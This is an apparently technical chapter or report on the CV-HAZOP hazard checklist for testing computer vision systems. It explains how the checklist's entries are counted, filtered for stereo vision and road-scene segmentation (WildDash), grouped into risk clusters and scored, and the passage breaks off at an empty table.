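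The seven basic guidewords each have rows for most of the 53 parameters. "No" has rows for every parameter except real-time performance. "Reverse" has rows for the fewest, 36, since many properties have no natural opposite.

The electronics have no rows for "close" or "remote", as the group reports, but other guidewords about space do apply to them. "Spatial periodic" and "spatial aperiodic" have rows for all five of the electronics' parameters, because a sensor is a grid of pixels and almost anything about it can vary across the grid. Overall, the electronics score about the same for space as the medium, the light sources and the algorithm. "In front of" and "behind" have rows for the fewest parameters, 11 and 13 of the 53. Both are much more useful for relations between objects, where guidewords about space do best.

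The group's view about time is right for the medium, which has by far the lowest share. "Before" and "after" have rows only for its wave properties, and "early" is hard to apply to something like fog, which has no set time to arrive. The view is less clearly right for the optomechanics. Their share is below average but practically the same as for the electronics and the light sources, and guidewords about space have a slightly lower share there than those about time.

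Of the 1,060 combinations in the table, 750 have a usable row. If 947 is the number of meanings, these 750 combinations average about 1.3 meanings each.

An empty combination may be covered by other rows. The position of an object has no rows for "more" or "less", but "close" and "remote" cover objects that are nearer or farther away than expected (HIDs 294 and 298). The intensity of a light source, however, has a row for "more" (HID 125, overexposure) but none for "less", and no other row fully covers it. A lamp that is dimmer than expected is a very ordinary hazard for a camera, and three other rows (HIDs 134, 148 and 185) refer the reader to the missing one. HID 128 mentions that a scene may be too dim, but only as one result of a completely different intensity. The HIDs are consecutive here, so the row was either never written or lost before the group numbered the list.

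### What a total leaves out

A long catalogue suggests a thorough search, but the total doesn't show how likely, how serious or how distinct the hazards are.

Each row counts as one entry, however often the situation it describes occurs. HID 138 covers light that changes slowly, as at sunrise and sunset, which any outdoor camera is exposed to twice a day. Most testers will never need to consider HID 272, which covers light scattered by rapid changes in the density of the medium (Brillouin scattering).

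The entries vary just as much in severity. In HID 1013, more of the scene is in focus than expected, so the program has more objects to process and takes longer. In HID 909, no light gets through the lens, but the sensor fails to detect this and keeps delivering made-up data. For a self-driving car, the first might cause a short delay and the second a crash.

Several rows can also describe much the same harm. Fifteen rows under Object and Objects have the same hazard entry, "Mismatch of objects in consecutive images". Each describes a change from one image to the next, such as in an object's size, colour or orientation, and most come in pairs, one for regular changes and one for irregular ones. A tester would still need different videos for an object that changes colour and one that turns round, but a program that can't follow changing objects could fail on all fifteen for the same reason.

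One entry can also cover very different scenes. HID 283 describes an object that is out of place in its surroundings, which would include both a sofa on a motorway and a horse in a supermarket. A program might recognise one and miss the other, so a single image is poor evidence that a dataset covers the entry.

These differences matter when a tester uses the catalogue to score a dataset. Zendel and colleagues suggest measuring a dataset's completeness as a percentage, such as 70% of all relevant hazards covered. Suppose 100 rows are relevant to an application, including HID 909 and the fifteen on mismatched objects. Adding videos for those fifteen would raise the dataset's score by 15 percentage points, while adding a test for the blind sensor (HID 909) would raise it by one.

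The score also depends on whether the tester counts rows or meanings. Dense dust in the air can scatter light, look like texture, reduce how far the camera can see, and make the medium less transparent. The checklist lists these effects in four rows (HIDs 240 to 243) that share one meaning. One dusty photograph could therefore add either four or one to the score, and the total number of relevant hazards would change as well. Two percentages are comparable only if both testers used the same unit and selected the same rows. Publishing the HIDs that a dataset covers would be more useful, because readers could see which hazards are missing.

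## How the catalogue is filtered for a particular task

Much of the catalogue is irrelevant to any one vision system. A program that reads number plates in a car park does not need tests for underwater scenes, and a program that examines one picture at a time has little use for rows about changes between pictures. Testers therefore have to pick out the rows that matter for their task, and often rewrite them, before they can use the catalogue.

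### The procedure

Zendel and colleagues ask testers to start by writing down the task's intent (what the program should achieve) and its domain (the conditions and surroundings in which it should work reliably). A stereo program for a warehouse robot and one for a car may have the same intent, but only the car's domain includes snow.

The testers then go through the catalogue row by row. The group's 2017 journal paper, which Zendel reprints, gives these steps, here slightly condensed:

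1. Check whether the situation in the meaning and consequence fields can arise in the task.
2. Check whether the example in the last field fits the task. If the row is too generic to use, add a new row with a more specific example.
3. Decide whether the hazard would be visible in the test data.
4. Record which test images contain the hazard, and create a new one if none does.

For a stereo program in a car, the Doppler shift of a moving lamp (HID 98) fails at the first step, because cars move too slowly to cause a noticeable shift. Fog that is thicker than expected (HID 183) passes every check. Starting the wrong version of the program (HID 1456) could happen in any car, but it fails at the third step because no photograph can show it.

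The steps rely on judgements of relevance throughout and contain no rule for settling disagreements. At one minute per row, reading all 1,470 rows would take one person about 25 hours. The group suggests that testers use earlier filterings of similar tasks as templates, and it planned to offer ready-made lists for common applications.

### Sorting 947 entries for stereo vision

The group first tried the procedure on stereo vision, for the 2015 paper. The intent was to compute a dense disparity image, with a disparity for as many pixels as possible, from two cameras in a fixed arrangement. To keep the exercise manageable, the group used only greyscale information, assumed that both cameras start and stop their exposures simultaneously, and ignored earlier images. The domain was indoor rooms and outdoor roads, including roads in snow, fog and rain.

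These simplifications rule out many entries. Ignoring earlier images, for example, eliminates the fifteen rows on mismatched objects in consecutive images. Using only greyscale makes unusual colours cast by a lamp (HID 79) less important.

Six computer vision experts, some of them new to the catalogue, sorted the 947 entries:

| Result | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to stereo vision | 552 | 58% |
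| Not determinable from the images alone | 106 | 11% |
| Relevant | 289 | 31% |

For the 106 entries in the middle row, the experts would have needed background knowledge that the existing test images did not provide. A lamp whose light has changed with age (HID 135) is a plausible example, since a photograph does not show how the lamp looked when it was new. Some of the 106 may well be hazards for stereo vision, so the true number of relevant entries could be from 289 to 395.

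The experts reworded about 20% of the hazards to make them easier to look for, which is about 58 entries if the percentage refers to the 289. They considered the others specific enough already. This was a lenient judgement, since one hazard in the list reads "Interference". The group presented the exercise only as a proof of concept and advised anyone who wanted to evaluate stereo vision properly to rework the simplifications. Two years later, it took a much stricter view of which hazards were specific enough.

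### From 750 entries to 117

For *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, the group filtered the catalogue for stereo vision again. The task was to calculate disparity maps of indoor and road scenes from a pair of images, without using earlier or later ones. This time they followed three rules: decide whether each entry is relevant, agree on a single summary that describes as precisely as possible what a test image must show, and remove duplicates.

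They first set aside most of the entries about time, which left about 750. They quickly discarded many of these as outside the scope of stereo vision. They then discussed and rewrote the remaining 350, dropped some as too extreme for the domain, and removed many others that duplicated entries already on the new list, leaving 117.

Some entries about movement passed the filter because their effect is visible in a single picture. HID 305, for instance, describes an object that moves faster than expected. In its stereo version, the object must move from left to right fast enough to cause noticeable motion blur.

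The group seems to have started from the 947 entries rather than the 1,470 rows, since it ended up with 750. Guidewords about time account for 224 of the 750 combinations with a usable row, or 30%. (The two totals of 750 match by coincidence.) If the share is the same among the 947 entries, about 280 of them involve time, and removing about 200 of those would fit the description "most". Starting from 1,470 rows, the group would have had to remove about 720, nearly half the catalogue. However, the starting list may have differed from the 2015 one, because Zendel and colleagues refer to an "improved version" of the checklist.

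### Why the two results are so far apart

It is odd that nearly the same task has 289 relevant hazards in one paper and 117 in another. A comparison of the stages explains most of the difference:

| Stage | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries at the start | 947 | About 750, after removing most entries about time |
| Entries left after removing those outside the scope | 289, plus 106 not determinable | 350 |
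| Removal of duplicates and extreme cases | None reported | 233 entries |
| Final list | 289 | 117 |

The 350 entries of 2017 fall between the 289 and 395 of 2015, so the two filterings roughly agree on how much of the catalogue concerns stereo vision. They differ afterwards, because the 2017 group removed two thirds of the remaining entries, a step the 2015 experts did not have.

Individual entries show the effect of removing duplicates. In 2015, the experts found examples of both HID 125 and HID 128, a lamp of completely unexpected intensity, in the stereo datasets, so they must have considered both relevant. The 2017 list includes HID 125 but omits HID 128, presumably because any photograph of such a lamp would also illustrate another entry on overexposure or underexposure. Similarly, the experts found examples of three entries on objects with little texture in 2015 (HIDs 444, 445 and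 449), and the 2017 list omits HID 445.

Of the two totals, 289 is the number of catalogue entries that apply to stereo vision, and 117 is the number of descriptions of test images. The second figure is more useful for planning a dataset because it is closer to the number of different scenes to photograph. The list of 289 entries is better for an engineer who wants to know every way an image might become too bright.

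Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) give the complete stereo list in the *Supplemental Material* published with their paper. It keeps only eight of the 43 rows on the position of a light source (HIDs 16 to 58): HIDs 21, 22, 26, 45, 46, 47, 50 and 52. Of the 35 rows it omits, eleven come from guidewords about time, three have only "MISSING" as their meaning, and five others contain little more than a reference to another row.

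The authors don't explain the individual omissions, but several of the reasons are easy to guess. HID 17 concerns only rendered images, and HID 27 duplicates HID 46. The differing shadow directions in HID 23 could confuse a program that analyses shadows, but a stereo program compares two pictures taken at the same moment under the same light. The shadows may even help it by adding texture to plain surfaces.

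The absence of both blooming rows (HIDs 28 and 48) from the eight is harder to explain. The stereo version of HID 45, a prominent lamp surrounded by large overexposed areas, would cover many images with this effect, but it does not mention blooming.

### Four entries in their stereo wording

Several entries on the stereo list depend on the epipolar line. Suppose the left camera records a point of light. That single image shows the light's direction but not its distance, so the light could be anywhere along a straight ray from the left camera. The right camera views this ray from the side, so the ray appears as a line in its image. This is the epipolar line, and the match for the point must lie on it.

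For two ideal cameras side by side with parallel axes, the epipolar lines are the rows of pixels. A point at height y in the left image can only match a point at the same height in the right one. A stereo program therefore searches along one row instead of the whole image, which greatly reduces the computation. It also means that two similar objects can cause a false match only if they appear in the same row.

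The next table gives the generic wording from the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* and the stereo wording, both slightly shortened:

| HID | Generic wording | Stereo wording |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Mirrors fake additional light sources, and the algorithm confuses the positions of light sources | A light source and its reflection are visible on the same epipolar line |
| 12 | Several light sources form a periodic arrangement; the hazards depend on combined parameters | A periodic row of light sources lies on the same epipolar line |
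| 26 | Part of a light source is visible, and parts of the image are overexposed | The border of the image cuts through a light source |
| 63 | A light source has both small and large extents, which leads to overexposure | A visible light source is long and thin, such as a neon tube, and creates an unusual overexposed area |

The generic entry for HID 6 could apply to almost any room with a lamp and a mirror. The full stereo version adds the example of a candle on a table with a large mirror directly behind it.

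A calculation shows why the shared line matters. The stereo system used earlier has a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, so the distance in metres is 350 divided by the disparity. The candle is 2 metres away and the mirror, which faces the cameras, is 2.5 metres away, so the reflection appears 3 metres away. The flame is at the height of the cameras and one metre to the right of the left camera.

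| | Position in left image | Position in right image | Disparity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | 350 | 175 | 175 | 2 m |
| Reflection | 233 | 117 | 117 | 3 m |

The positions are in pixels to the right of the image centre. If the program matches the candle in the left image with the reflection in the right one, the disparity is 350 − 117 = 233 pixels, and the program places the candle 1.5 metres away. If it matches the reflection in the left image with the candle in the right one, the disparity is about 58 pixels and the distance is 6 metres. Even if the program matches the reflection correctly, it places the reflection half a metre behind the glass. If the flame were well above the cameras, the candle and its reflection would appear in different rows, and the program would never compare them.

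Specialisation can fill in parameters that a generic entry leaves open. For example, the stereo version of HID 12 specifies one such parameter, the position of the lamps in the image. It also notes that lamps can line up this way at large distances or along the horizon.

If the camera is level, a lamp at height Y above it and distance Z appears f · Y / Z pixels above the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 700 pixels, two street lamps 5 metres above the camera, at distances of 20 and 25 metres, appear 175 and 140 pixels above the horizon, so they are in different rows. At 500 and 505 metres, both appear about 7 pixels above it, and a program can easily mistake one lamp for its neighbour.

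The wording of **HID 26** becomes simpler and doesn't mention stereo vision. A single photograph is enough to check whether the border cuts the lamp. The situation is still difficult for a stereo program because the lamp appears in different places in the two images. A lamp 10 metres away has a disparity of 35 pixels in the system above. If the lamp is 30 pixels wide and the left border of the left image cuts through it, it lies completely outside the right image, so the program has nothing to match it with.

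The generic version of HID 63 is so abstract that few readers would think of a neon tube. The stereo version is much clearer, but it seems less precise than the stereo versions of HIDs 6 and 12 because it omits the tube's orientation. A horizontal tube follows the epipolar line, so the same white pixels repeat along a long stretch of the row and the program can match only the ends reliably. A vertical tube is much easier to match because it crosses each row at one narrow spot.

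Other entries refer to how stereo programs work. In HID 326, a large, thin object stands so that one camera sees only its edge while the other also sees its surface. In HID 275, a cloud or a tablecloth breaks into pieces so small that the program may discard them as noise.

### How specialisation reduces ambiguity

The group rewrote the entries because different analysts could read the same generic entry differently. For HID 63, one analyst might look for a long tube, and another for a scene lit by a small lamp and a large window. Both readings fit "small and large extents". If the analysts then examined different datasets, part of the difference between their results would come from how they read the entry rather than from the images.

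Specialisation moves this decision earlier. The experts agree on one reading, write it down, and give every analyst the same text. Zendel et al. also found that the list needs to be revised after analysts first use it, to clear up misunderstandings and remove further duplicates.

This is an improvement because someone who disagrees with a result can now compare the picture with a fairly concrete description. But a photograph of the small lamp and the large window no longer counts for HID 63, even though it satisfied the generic entry. If the experts choose a narrow reading, they may exclude a hazard that the generic entry covered. A tester with a new task should therefore start from the generic catalogue instead of adapting the 117 entries.

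Some ambiguity also remains, because Zendel and colleagues use words such as "noticeable" and "considerable" without giving a threshold. Two analysts can still disagree about how much blur is enough, and analysts did disagree about some of the images they found.

The list also contains some duplication. The stereo version of HID 7 requires a light source and its clear reflection, almost perfectly aligned on the same epipolar line. A photograph of the candle and the mirror would satisfy both HID 6 and HID 7. In the generic catalogue, one row is about confusing the positions of lamps and the other is about detecting too many lamps, but this distinction disappears when the task is to measure depth.

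### Filtering for road scenes

For WildDash, the group applied the same method to semantic segmentation, in which a program assigns every pixel to a category such as road, car or person. The group removed most entries about time because the program had to work from one image, then reviewed the remaining entries and reworded those that fitted. The WildDash paper, which Zendel reprints, doesn't report how many entries were left at each stage, so nobody can compare this filtering with the two for stereo vision.

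For this task, all images show traffic from the front of a vehicle, at an angle similar to a driver's view. The camera is either outside the vehicle or behind the windscreen. Dirt, raindrops and reflections on the windscreen are relevant because the camera may be behind it.

The authors took most of their categories from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes recorded mainly in German cities, and extended the definitions to cover the rest of the world. For example, a motorised rickshaw counts as a motorcycle unless its main purpose is to carry goods. Without such a rule, experts could not decide whether an unusual vehicle is a hazard for the program or lies outside its task, so stating the intent clearly before filtering prevents some disagreements.

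### The Toronto filter

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), a group led from the University of Toronto, filtered the catalogue to help set reliability requirements for programs that recognise objects in images. The basic rule in their paper, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the program's decision either. To test this, they altered existing photographs by computer, for instance by adding blur or frost. They used CV-HAZOP to decide which alterations correspond to hazards that could occur in reality.

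They removed three kinds of entry:

- entries under the Algorithm location, because these change the program and not the image
- entries on the number of observers, because an alteration to a single image cannot represent how several cameras interact
- entries about time, because a single altered image cannot show a change over time

The filtering left 954 of the 1,470 rows. Of the 516 rows they removed, 193 belong to the Algorithm location, so the other two rules account for 323. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, their annotated copy of the catalogue, uses colour to mark the rows they removed. Its legend defines yellow as "not safety-related image transformations" and blue as "not applicable for our approach".

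Their filter is much coarser than the one for stereo vision. It removes whole categories of rows, so a second person could repeat most of it without expert knowledge. It does not merge duplicates or rewrite entries. If applied strictly, the rule about time would also remove rows on motion blur, such as HID 305, although blur is visible in a single picture and the stereo list keeps that row.

Hu and colleagues then worked in the opposite direction from the AIT group, starting with image alterations that already existed in software and looking for a catalogue entry to match each one. For each alteration, they identified its corresponding location, then the parameter it changes, then the guideword that describes the change. For example, defocus blur changes the camera's focus, which corresponds to HID 1018.

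They took 50 alterations from Albumentations, a software library for editing images, and ImageNet-C, a benchmark that tests image recognition on degraded pictures. They reduced these in three steps:

| Step | Alterations left |
|---|---|
| All alterations from the two sources | 50 |
| Keep those that match a catalogue entry | 45 |
| Keep those that can vary continuously in strength | 31 |
| Keep one for each catalogue entry | 8 |

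The eight are contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter (random changes of colour), JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, and changes to the red, green and blue values.

The requirement for continuous strength comes from the way they measured human performance. About 2,000 people took part in experiments that established how far each alteration can go before people start to make mistakes. The authors measure the visible change between an original image x and an altered image x′ as

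Δ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, is a standard estimate of how much visual information survives an alteration. A value of 1 means no loss. They set Δ to zero if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture. For frost, their requirement is that a program's accuracy should not fall as long as Δ is at most 0.84. An alteration that is either present or absent, such as turning an image upside down, has no such range.

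Matching against the catalogue excluded only five of the 50 alterations, which is unsurprising because it is easy to find one row among 954 that resembles almost any change to an image. The last step is ambiguous. Brightening a photograph, for example, could represent a lamp that is too strong (HID 125), a surface that reflects too much (HID 479) or an aperture that is too wide (HID 1043). Someone who chose the location differently might group the 31 alterations differently and get a number other than eight.

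The eight alterations are practical for testing image recognition, but they cover a tiny part of the 954 rows. Changing an image's brightness or contrast cannot produce the candle in front of the mirror, because that requires a new scene.

### Filtering by severity

The filters above give each entry a yes or a no, except for the 106 that the experts in 2015 could not determine. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) describes a filter that also accounts for severity. It starts from a list of thirty factors that degrade camera images and does not use CV-HAZOP.

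Experts first judge how relevant and how severe each factor is for the system's task and surroundings. The authors then classify the factors by whether they change pixels' brightness and colour, their position, or both. They also identify which factors depend on each other. Finally, they divide each factor into levels. Scratches on a lens, for example, can be visually insignificant, tolerable for the program, or bad enough to prevent it from detecting objects.

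Adding levels of this kind would make a specialised CV-HAZOP list more useful. An entry that requires "noticeable" motion blur could instead require three images with different amounts of blur. Analysts would then have less to argue about, and the list would follow the AIT group's own advice to include hazards at increasing strengths. But the boundary between tolerable and harmful levels depends on the program, so testers would have to set it again for each system.

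## How entries were grouped

The AIT group has sorted the catalogue's entries in three ways, by what causes the hazard, how the program should respond to it, and how it affects the image. For example, HID 63 from the stereo list is a long, thin lamp such as a neon tube. It belongs to Light Sources by cause, because the lamp's shape is unusual. It is a border case by expected response, which means that the program should still cope. It belongs with other overexposed images by effect.

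### By cause

The catalogue is ordered by cause, with each row listed under the location where the problem begins. This order suits people who can change the scene or the camera. For example, an engineer who knows that the aperture was open too wide (HID 1043) can narrow it.

The group had only the finished images when it searched existing stereo datasets for hazards, and it summarised most of the hazards it found by effect. In the journal paper that Zendel reprints, overexposure covers eight HIDs from five locations, and underexposure covers six HIDs from four locations.

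### By expected behaviour

*Analyzing Computer Vision Data* has the subtitle *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. The three adjectives stand for three kinds of test case that software testers already used:

- A positive test case is an ordinary input that should cause the program no trouble.
- A border case lies at the edge of what the specification covers, but the program should still produce a meaningful result.
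- A negative test case is one where the testers expect the program to fail. It should fail in a defined way, for example by marking part of its output as invalid.

The distinction affects scoring. Suppose a tenth of the pixels in a test image show a mirror, and a stereo program cannot measure depth there. An ordinary benchmark gives the program at most 90% if it marks these pixels as invalid, but up to 90.5% if it guesses and gets one in twenty of them right by luck. As Zendel points out, this rewards programs for making up results instead of reporting failure, which is dangerous if a car acts on those results.

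HID 0 in the stereo list is a scene without any light. For this entry, Zendel and colleagues want an image that consists mostly of sensor noise, to find out whether the system detects that its output is untrustworthy.

In the 2017 study, 50 of the 117 stereo entries had no example in any of the datasets that the group examined. The paper prints 32 of them as suggestions for new datasets, 16 as border cases and 16 as negative ones. The next table rewords them and arranges them by location:

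| Location | Border cases | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| Light Sources | A lamp and its reflection on one epipolar line (6); a regular row of lamps on one epipolar line (12); a neon tube with an unusual overexposed area (63); a projected pattern that causes different moiré patterns in the two images (107) | None |
| Medium | Particles in one half of the scene and none in the other (259) | A cloud of pollen or small leaves that obscures the whole scene (245) |
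| Object | Two objects of different sizes that look identical in the image (310); a growing or shrinking object with motion blur (341); a shiny object that mirrors things on the same epipolar line (479); two entangled, partly transparent objects (523) | A transparent object that surrounds and distorts an opaque one (504) |
| Objects | A reflection of the camera, with possible false matches (694); a rainbow effect in mist (754); coloured rings, as on an oil slick (758) | A concave mirror that shows part of the scene upside down (695); a camera between two facing mirrors (719) |
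| Observer - Optomechanics | Two cameras that each see more than 135 degrees (803); a lens hood that blocks the corners (918); similar amounts of dirt on both lenses, in different places (926); large moiré patterns that differ between the images (1091) | Identical left and right images of a varied scene (790); dust or dried mud on one lens (916); a cracked lens (921); rolling shutter (933); coloured fringes along edges (955); dark corners and many close objects (983); one camera slightly out of focus (1094); lens reflections that copy objects (1105) |
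| Observer - Electronics | None | Strongly rectangular pixels (1162); strong fixed noise in a well-lit scene (1166); one camera that delivers a negative or swapped colours (1261); a wrong brightness scale (1265) |

Twelve of the 16 negative cases concern the camera, compared with four of the border cases. The group, then, mostly expected programs to cope with awkward scenes and to report defective images.

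HID 790 shows why a report is needed. If a wiring fault sends one camera's picture to both inputs, every pixel matches perfectly at a disparity of 0. The depth formula then gives an infinite distance for the whole scene, so a car that relied on the result would detect no obstacles.

The line between border and negative cases depends on the task. Zendel and colleagues note that not every program has to handle very wide lenses, or rain and snow. They chose a broad domain, so they expected programs to handle a lot. A different task can also turn a negative case into a border case. Rolling shutter (HID 933) is a negative case on their list, but the developers of a robot with rolling-shutter cameras would have to treat it as a border case, because a program that reported failure whenever the robot turned would be useless.

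Some of the choices are hard to understand even for the group's own task. Dirt on both lenses is a border case, while dried mud on one lens is a negative case, although one clean lens would seem to be an advantage. The mud entry specifies a partly defocused area, which may be the reason, but the paper doesn't explain individual decisions.

The road-scene dataset WildDash includes 15 negative cases among the 156 images of its benchmark. Five are altered road scenes, such as one turned upside down. Five are noise or nearly empty pictures, including a close-up of a white wall. The other five show something outside the task, such as an aquarium or an anthill. The white wall is negative only because the task is to label road scenes, whereas an indoor robot would be expected to handle walls.

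On these images, Zendel and colleagues accept "invalid" as a correct answer, and where an unambiguous label exists, they accept that label too. The road in an upside-down street scene is still a road, for example, and they did not want to penalise a program for labelling it as one.

### By effect: the ten risk clusters

For WildDash, Zendel and colleagues merged their specialised entries into ten risk clusters by their effect on the image. They would have preferred a separate result for every hazard, but they give two reasons against it.

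One is a shortage of images. Murschitz (2018), in *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*, gives a figure of more than 15 frames for each hazard and severity level. If the road list were as long as the stereo list, with 117 entries and two levels of severity each, this would take

117 × 2 × 16 = 3,744

frames, assuming that each showed one hazard. Ten clusters need 320 on the same assumption. In practice a frame often shows several hazards, so fewer will do, and the first WildDash had 211 frames besides the negative cases.

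The other reason is that the cause of a flaw in an image often can't be determined from the image alone. WildDash consists of frames from dashcam videos on YouTube. If a frame is blurred, the car may have hit a bump or the camera may have been out of focus, and the group had no access to the camera to find out.

The definitions below combine those in the 2018 paper with the current ones on the WildDash website:

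| Cluster | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Blur | Motion blur, poor focus and compression artefacts |
| Coverage | Snow, leaves or unusual markings that hide or change the normal road surface |
| Distortion | Visible lens distortion, as from a wide-angle lens |
| Hood | Parts of the camera's own vehicle, such as the bonnet or a mirror |
| Occlusion | Objects that other objects partly hide or that the image border cuts off |
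| Overexposure | Areas that are too bright, glare and halos |
| Particles | Fog, mist, rain or snow in the air |
| Underexposure | Areas that are too dark, twilight and night scenes |
| Variations | Unusual examples of a category, such as a one-of-a-kind car |
| Windscreen | Smudges, raindrops, wipers and reflections of the car's interior |

The clusters are only partly based on effects. The hood and windscreen clusters are named after parts of the car, and a raindrop changes cluster when it lands on the glass. Keeping the cause is sensible in these cases because it is usually obvious.

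The 2018 paper doesn't list which HIDs went into which cluster. As an illustration, these six entries from four locations would all fit under blur:

| HID | Location | What happens | What would reduce the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 | Medium | Particles move faster than expected | A shorter exposure |
| 305 | Object | An object moves sideways faster than expected | A shorter exposure |
| 365 | Object | An object rotates during the exposure | A shorter exposure |
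| 904 | Observer - Optomechanics | The camera moves too fast | A steadier mount or a shorter exposure |
| 1018 | Observer - Optomechanics | The camera is out of focus | Refocusing |
| 1121 | Observer - Electronics | The exposure is too long for the movement | A shorter exposure |

HID 271 could equally go under particles, because fast snowflakes both smear and hide what is behind them.

An engineer loses the information in the last column when the entries are merged. In the earlier example of motion blur, reducing the exposure to a tenth cuts the blur from 7 pixels to 0.7. With a badly focused lens, the same change leaves the blur as it was and makes the picture darker. An engineer who knows only that the program does badly on blurred images can't tell which result to expect. The catalogue's ordering by cause would help, but only if somebody can establish the cause.

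### Severity levels and impact

The group rated every WildDash frame for each of the ten clusters. The rating is "high" if the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or the appearance of people or vehicles, "low" if it is present to a lesser degree, and "none" if it is absent. A frame from a rainy night might be rated "high" for underexposure, "low" for particles and "none" for distortion.

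With these ratings, the group can divide the benchmark into three subsets for each cluster and score a program on each one. The score S for a subset is the intersection over union (IoU), averaged over all labels. For the label "car", the IoU is the number of pixels labelled as car in both the program's output and the ground truth, divided by the number labelled as car in at least one of them. If the ground truth has 100 car pixels and the program marks 90, of which 80 are right, the IoU is 80 / 110, or 73%.

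The impact of a hazard is the share of the score that a program loses because of it:

impact = 1 − min(S_low, S_high) / max(S_none, S_low).

The "low" subset appears in both halves because the group considers these frames borderline, so they may resemble either the affected or the unaffected ones.

In the 2018 paper, the printed formula has S_none and S_high swapped. The paper's own results reveal the mistake. For overexposure, a program trained on the street scenes of the Mapillary Vistas dataset scored 32.2 on frames rated "none", 23.5 on "low" and 17.0 on "high". The formula above gives

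1 − 17.0 / 32.2 = 0.47,

which is the published impact. The printed version gives 1 − 23.5 / 23.5 = 0, as if overexposure did no harm. The other nine published impacts also fit the corrected formula, apart from rounding. The WildDash website has the terms in the right order, although it writes a loss as a negative percentage.

Even the corrected formula can never give an impact below zero, because its numerator is never greater than S_low and its denominator is never smaller than S_low. Random differences between subsets therefore always look like harm. For blur, the same program scored 31.0 on "none", 28.6 on "low" and 32.8 on "high". It did best on the most blurred frames, yet the formula gives an impact of 0.08. Zendel and colleagues name blur among the hazards with a high impact, but these figures do not support that.

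The subsets also contain different scenes, so they can differ in more than the hazard. Tunnel frames scored 19.6, compared with 29.8 for the whole benchmark. The group attributes this to darkness, uniform surfaces and the small number of tunnels in the training data. Tunnel frames count towards underexposure, so some of the apparent harm from darkness may come from how few tunnels the program was trained on.

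For occlusion, the group adjusted the scoring to count only people and vehicles, leaving out the largest one in the image because it is normally in front and fully visible.

Merging entries can also hide differences within a cluster. The Particles cluster covers both heavy rain and a few snowflakes, and its results varied so much that the researchers planned to split it in two.

### WildDash 2

*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) presented a second version of WildDash with 5,032 frames, more than twenty times as many as the first. A test version had been online since June 2020, according to the changelog on the WildDash website. The group kept the same ten clusters and severity levels. It did not split the particles cluster, although in 2018 it had expected to add more clusters.

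The task changed to panoptic segmentation, in which a program labels every pixel and also separates individual objects, so that a row of parked cars becomes several cars. The measure is panoptic quality (PQ). A predicted segment counts as a match if its IoU with a true segment of the same category is above 0.5. Then

PQ = (sum of the IoUs of all matches) / (matches + ½ false alarms + ½ misses).

If a program finds two of three cars with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.9, and reports one car that isn't there, its PQ for cars is 1.7 / 3, or 57%.

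Zendel and colleagues tested two programs. They trained one on Mapillary Vistas only, and gave the other further training on a mixture of Mapillary and WildDash 2 frames. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares two sets of scores by rank, to check whether each impact could be due to chance. The table gives the share of frames at each severity level and the loss in PQ. A dagger marks results with a p-value below 0.05, meaning a difference that large would be unlikely if the hazard had no effect.

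| Cluster | Frames rated low | Frames rated high | Loss, Mapillary only | Loss, with WildDash 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 43.4% | 6.0% | 22.6% † | 15.5% |
| Coverage | 16.0% | 10.6% | 46.6% † | 21.0% † |
| Distortion | 9.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hood | 16.3% | 18.9% | 8.8% | 6.3% † |
| Occlusion | 34.0% | 41.0% | 3.3% † | 2.6% |
| Overexposure | 6.8% | 8.2% | 15.7% † | 6.7% |
| Particles | 4.4% | 1.9% | 30.0% † | 14.8% |
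| Windscreen | 33.3% | 4.1% | 28.7% † | 26.3% † |
| Underexposure | 5.7% | 6.7% | 28.4% † | 11.0% † |
| Variations | 5.2% | 0.5% | 12.3% | 6.1% |

Only about five frames have a "high" rating for distortion, so the zero for distortion does not show that programs cope with it. The group found hardly any strongly distorted frames in public videos. It had added artificial distortion to a few frames of the first WildDash but chose not to do so again, to keep the new dataset realistic. Particles are also scarce, because falling rain is often invisible in a still picture or ends up on the windscreen. Fewer than a hundred frames are rated "high" for particles, so splitting the cluster would have left little to test on.

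The extra training more than halved the loss from coverage and underexposure but barely changed the loss from the windscreen. Grouping by effect is most useful for this kind of training, because a developer can respond to poor results on dark images by adding more dark images, without knowing why each one is dark.

The clusters can also distinguish programs with similar overall scores. On the WildDash leaderboard, two programs have combined scores of 27.8% and 27.4%, but particles reduce the first program's score by 22% and the second's by 42%. This difference would matter to someone choosing a program for a foggy region.

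WildDash 2 has many more negative cases, 144 of the 776 frames in the benchmark, including drone footage and an indoor volleyball match. The ground truth for these frames contains whatever labels could reasonably apply. The scoring replaces any pixels that a program marks as invalid with the correct answer. A program that marked every pixel as invalid would get full marks on these frames, so the result means little without the score on ordinary road scenes. The two programs in the table scored 17.1% and 21.1% on the negative frames.

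Rating thousands of frames by hand is slow, so Zendel and colleagues trained ten image classifiers, one for each cluster, to predict the severity level. They used 80% of the frames for training and the rest for testing. The hood classifier was right for 93.1% of the test frames, while the blur classifier was right for only 53.0%.

Accuracy can be misleading when a hazard is rare. The classifier for variations was right 94.4% of the time, but it detected only 8 of the 64 frames that contained an unusual object. Always answering "none" would have been right 94.0% of the time. The group therefore also reports the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that are detected. Averaged over the three severity levels, F1 was 90.4% for hood and 39.1% for variations.

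Zendel and colleagues consider the classifiers good enough for a first sorting of video frames but too unreliable to identify hazards in arbitrary driving scenes. For six clusters (coverage, hood, occlusion, overexposure, windscreen and underexposure), they estimate that the classifiers cut the work of finding interesting frames to about a tenth.

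## Example images and whether the hazards they show are difficult

The catalogue is a table of text, and the AIT group has published example images for only a small share of its entries. The 2017 journal paper, which Zendel reprints, contains two sets of these images. One shows eight entries, which together cover all seven locations. The other matches seven entries to frames from existing stereo datasets.

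| HID | Location | Situation | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
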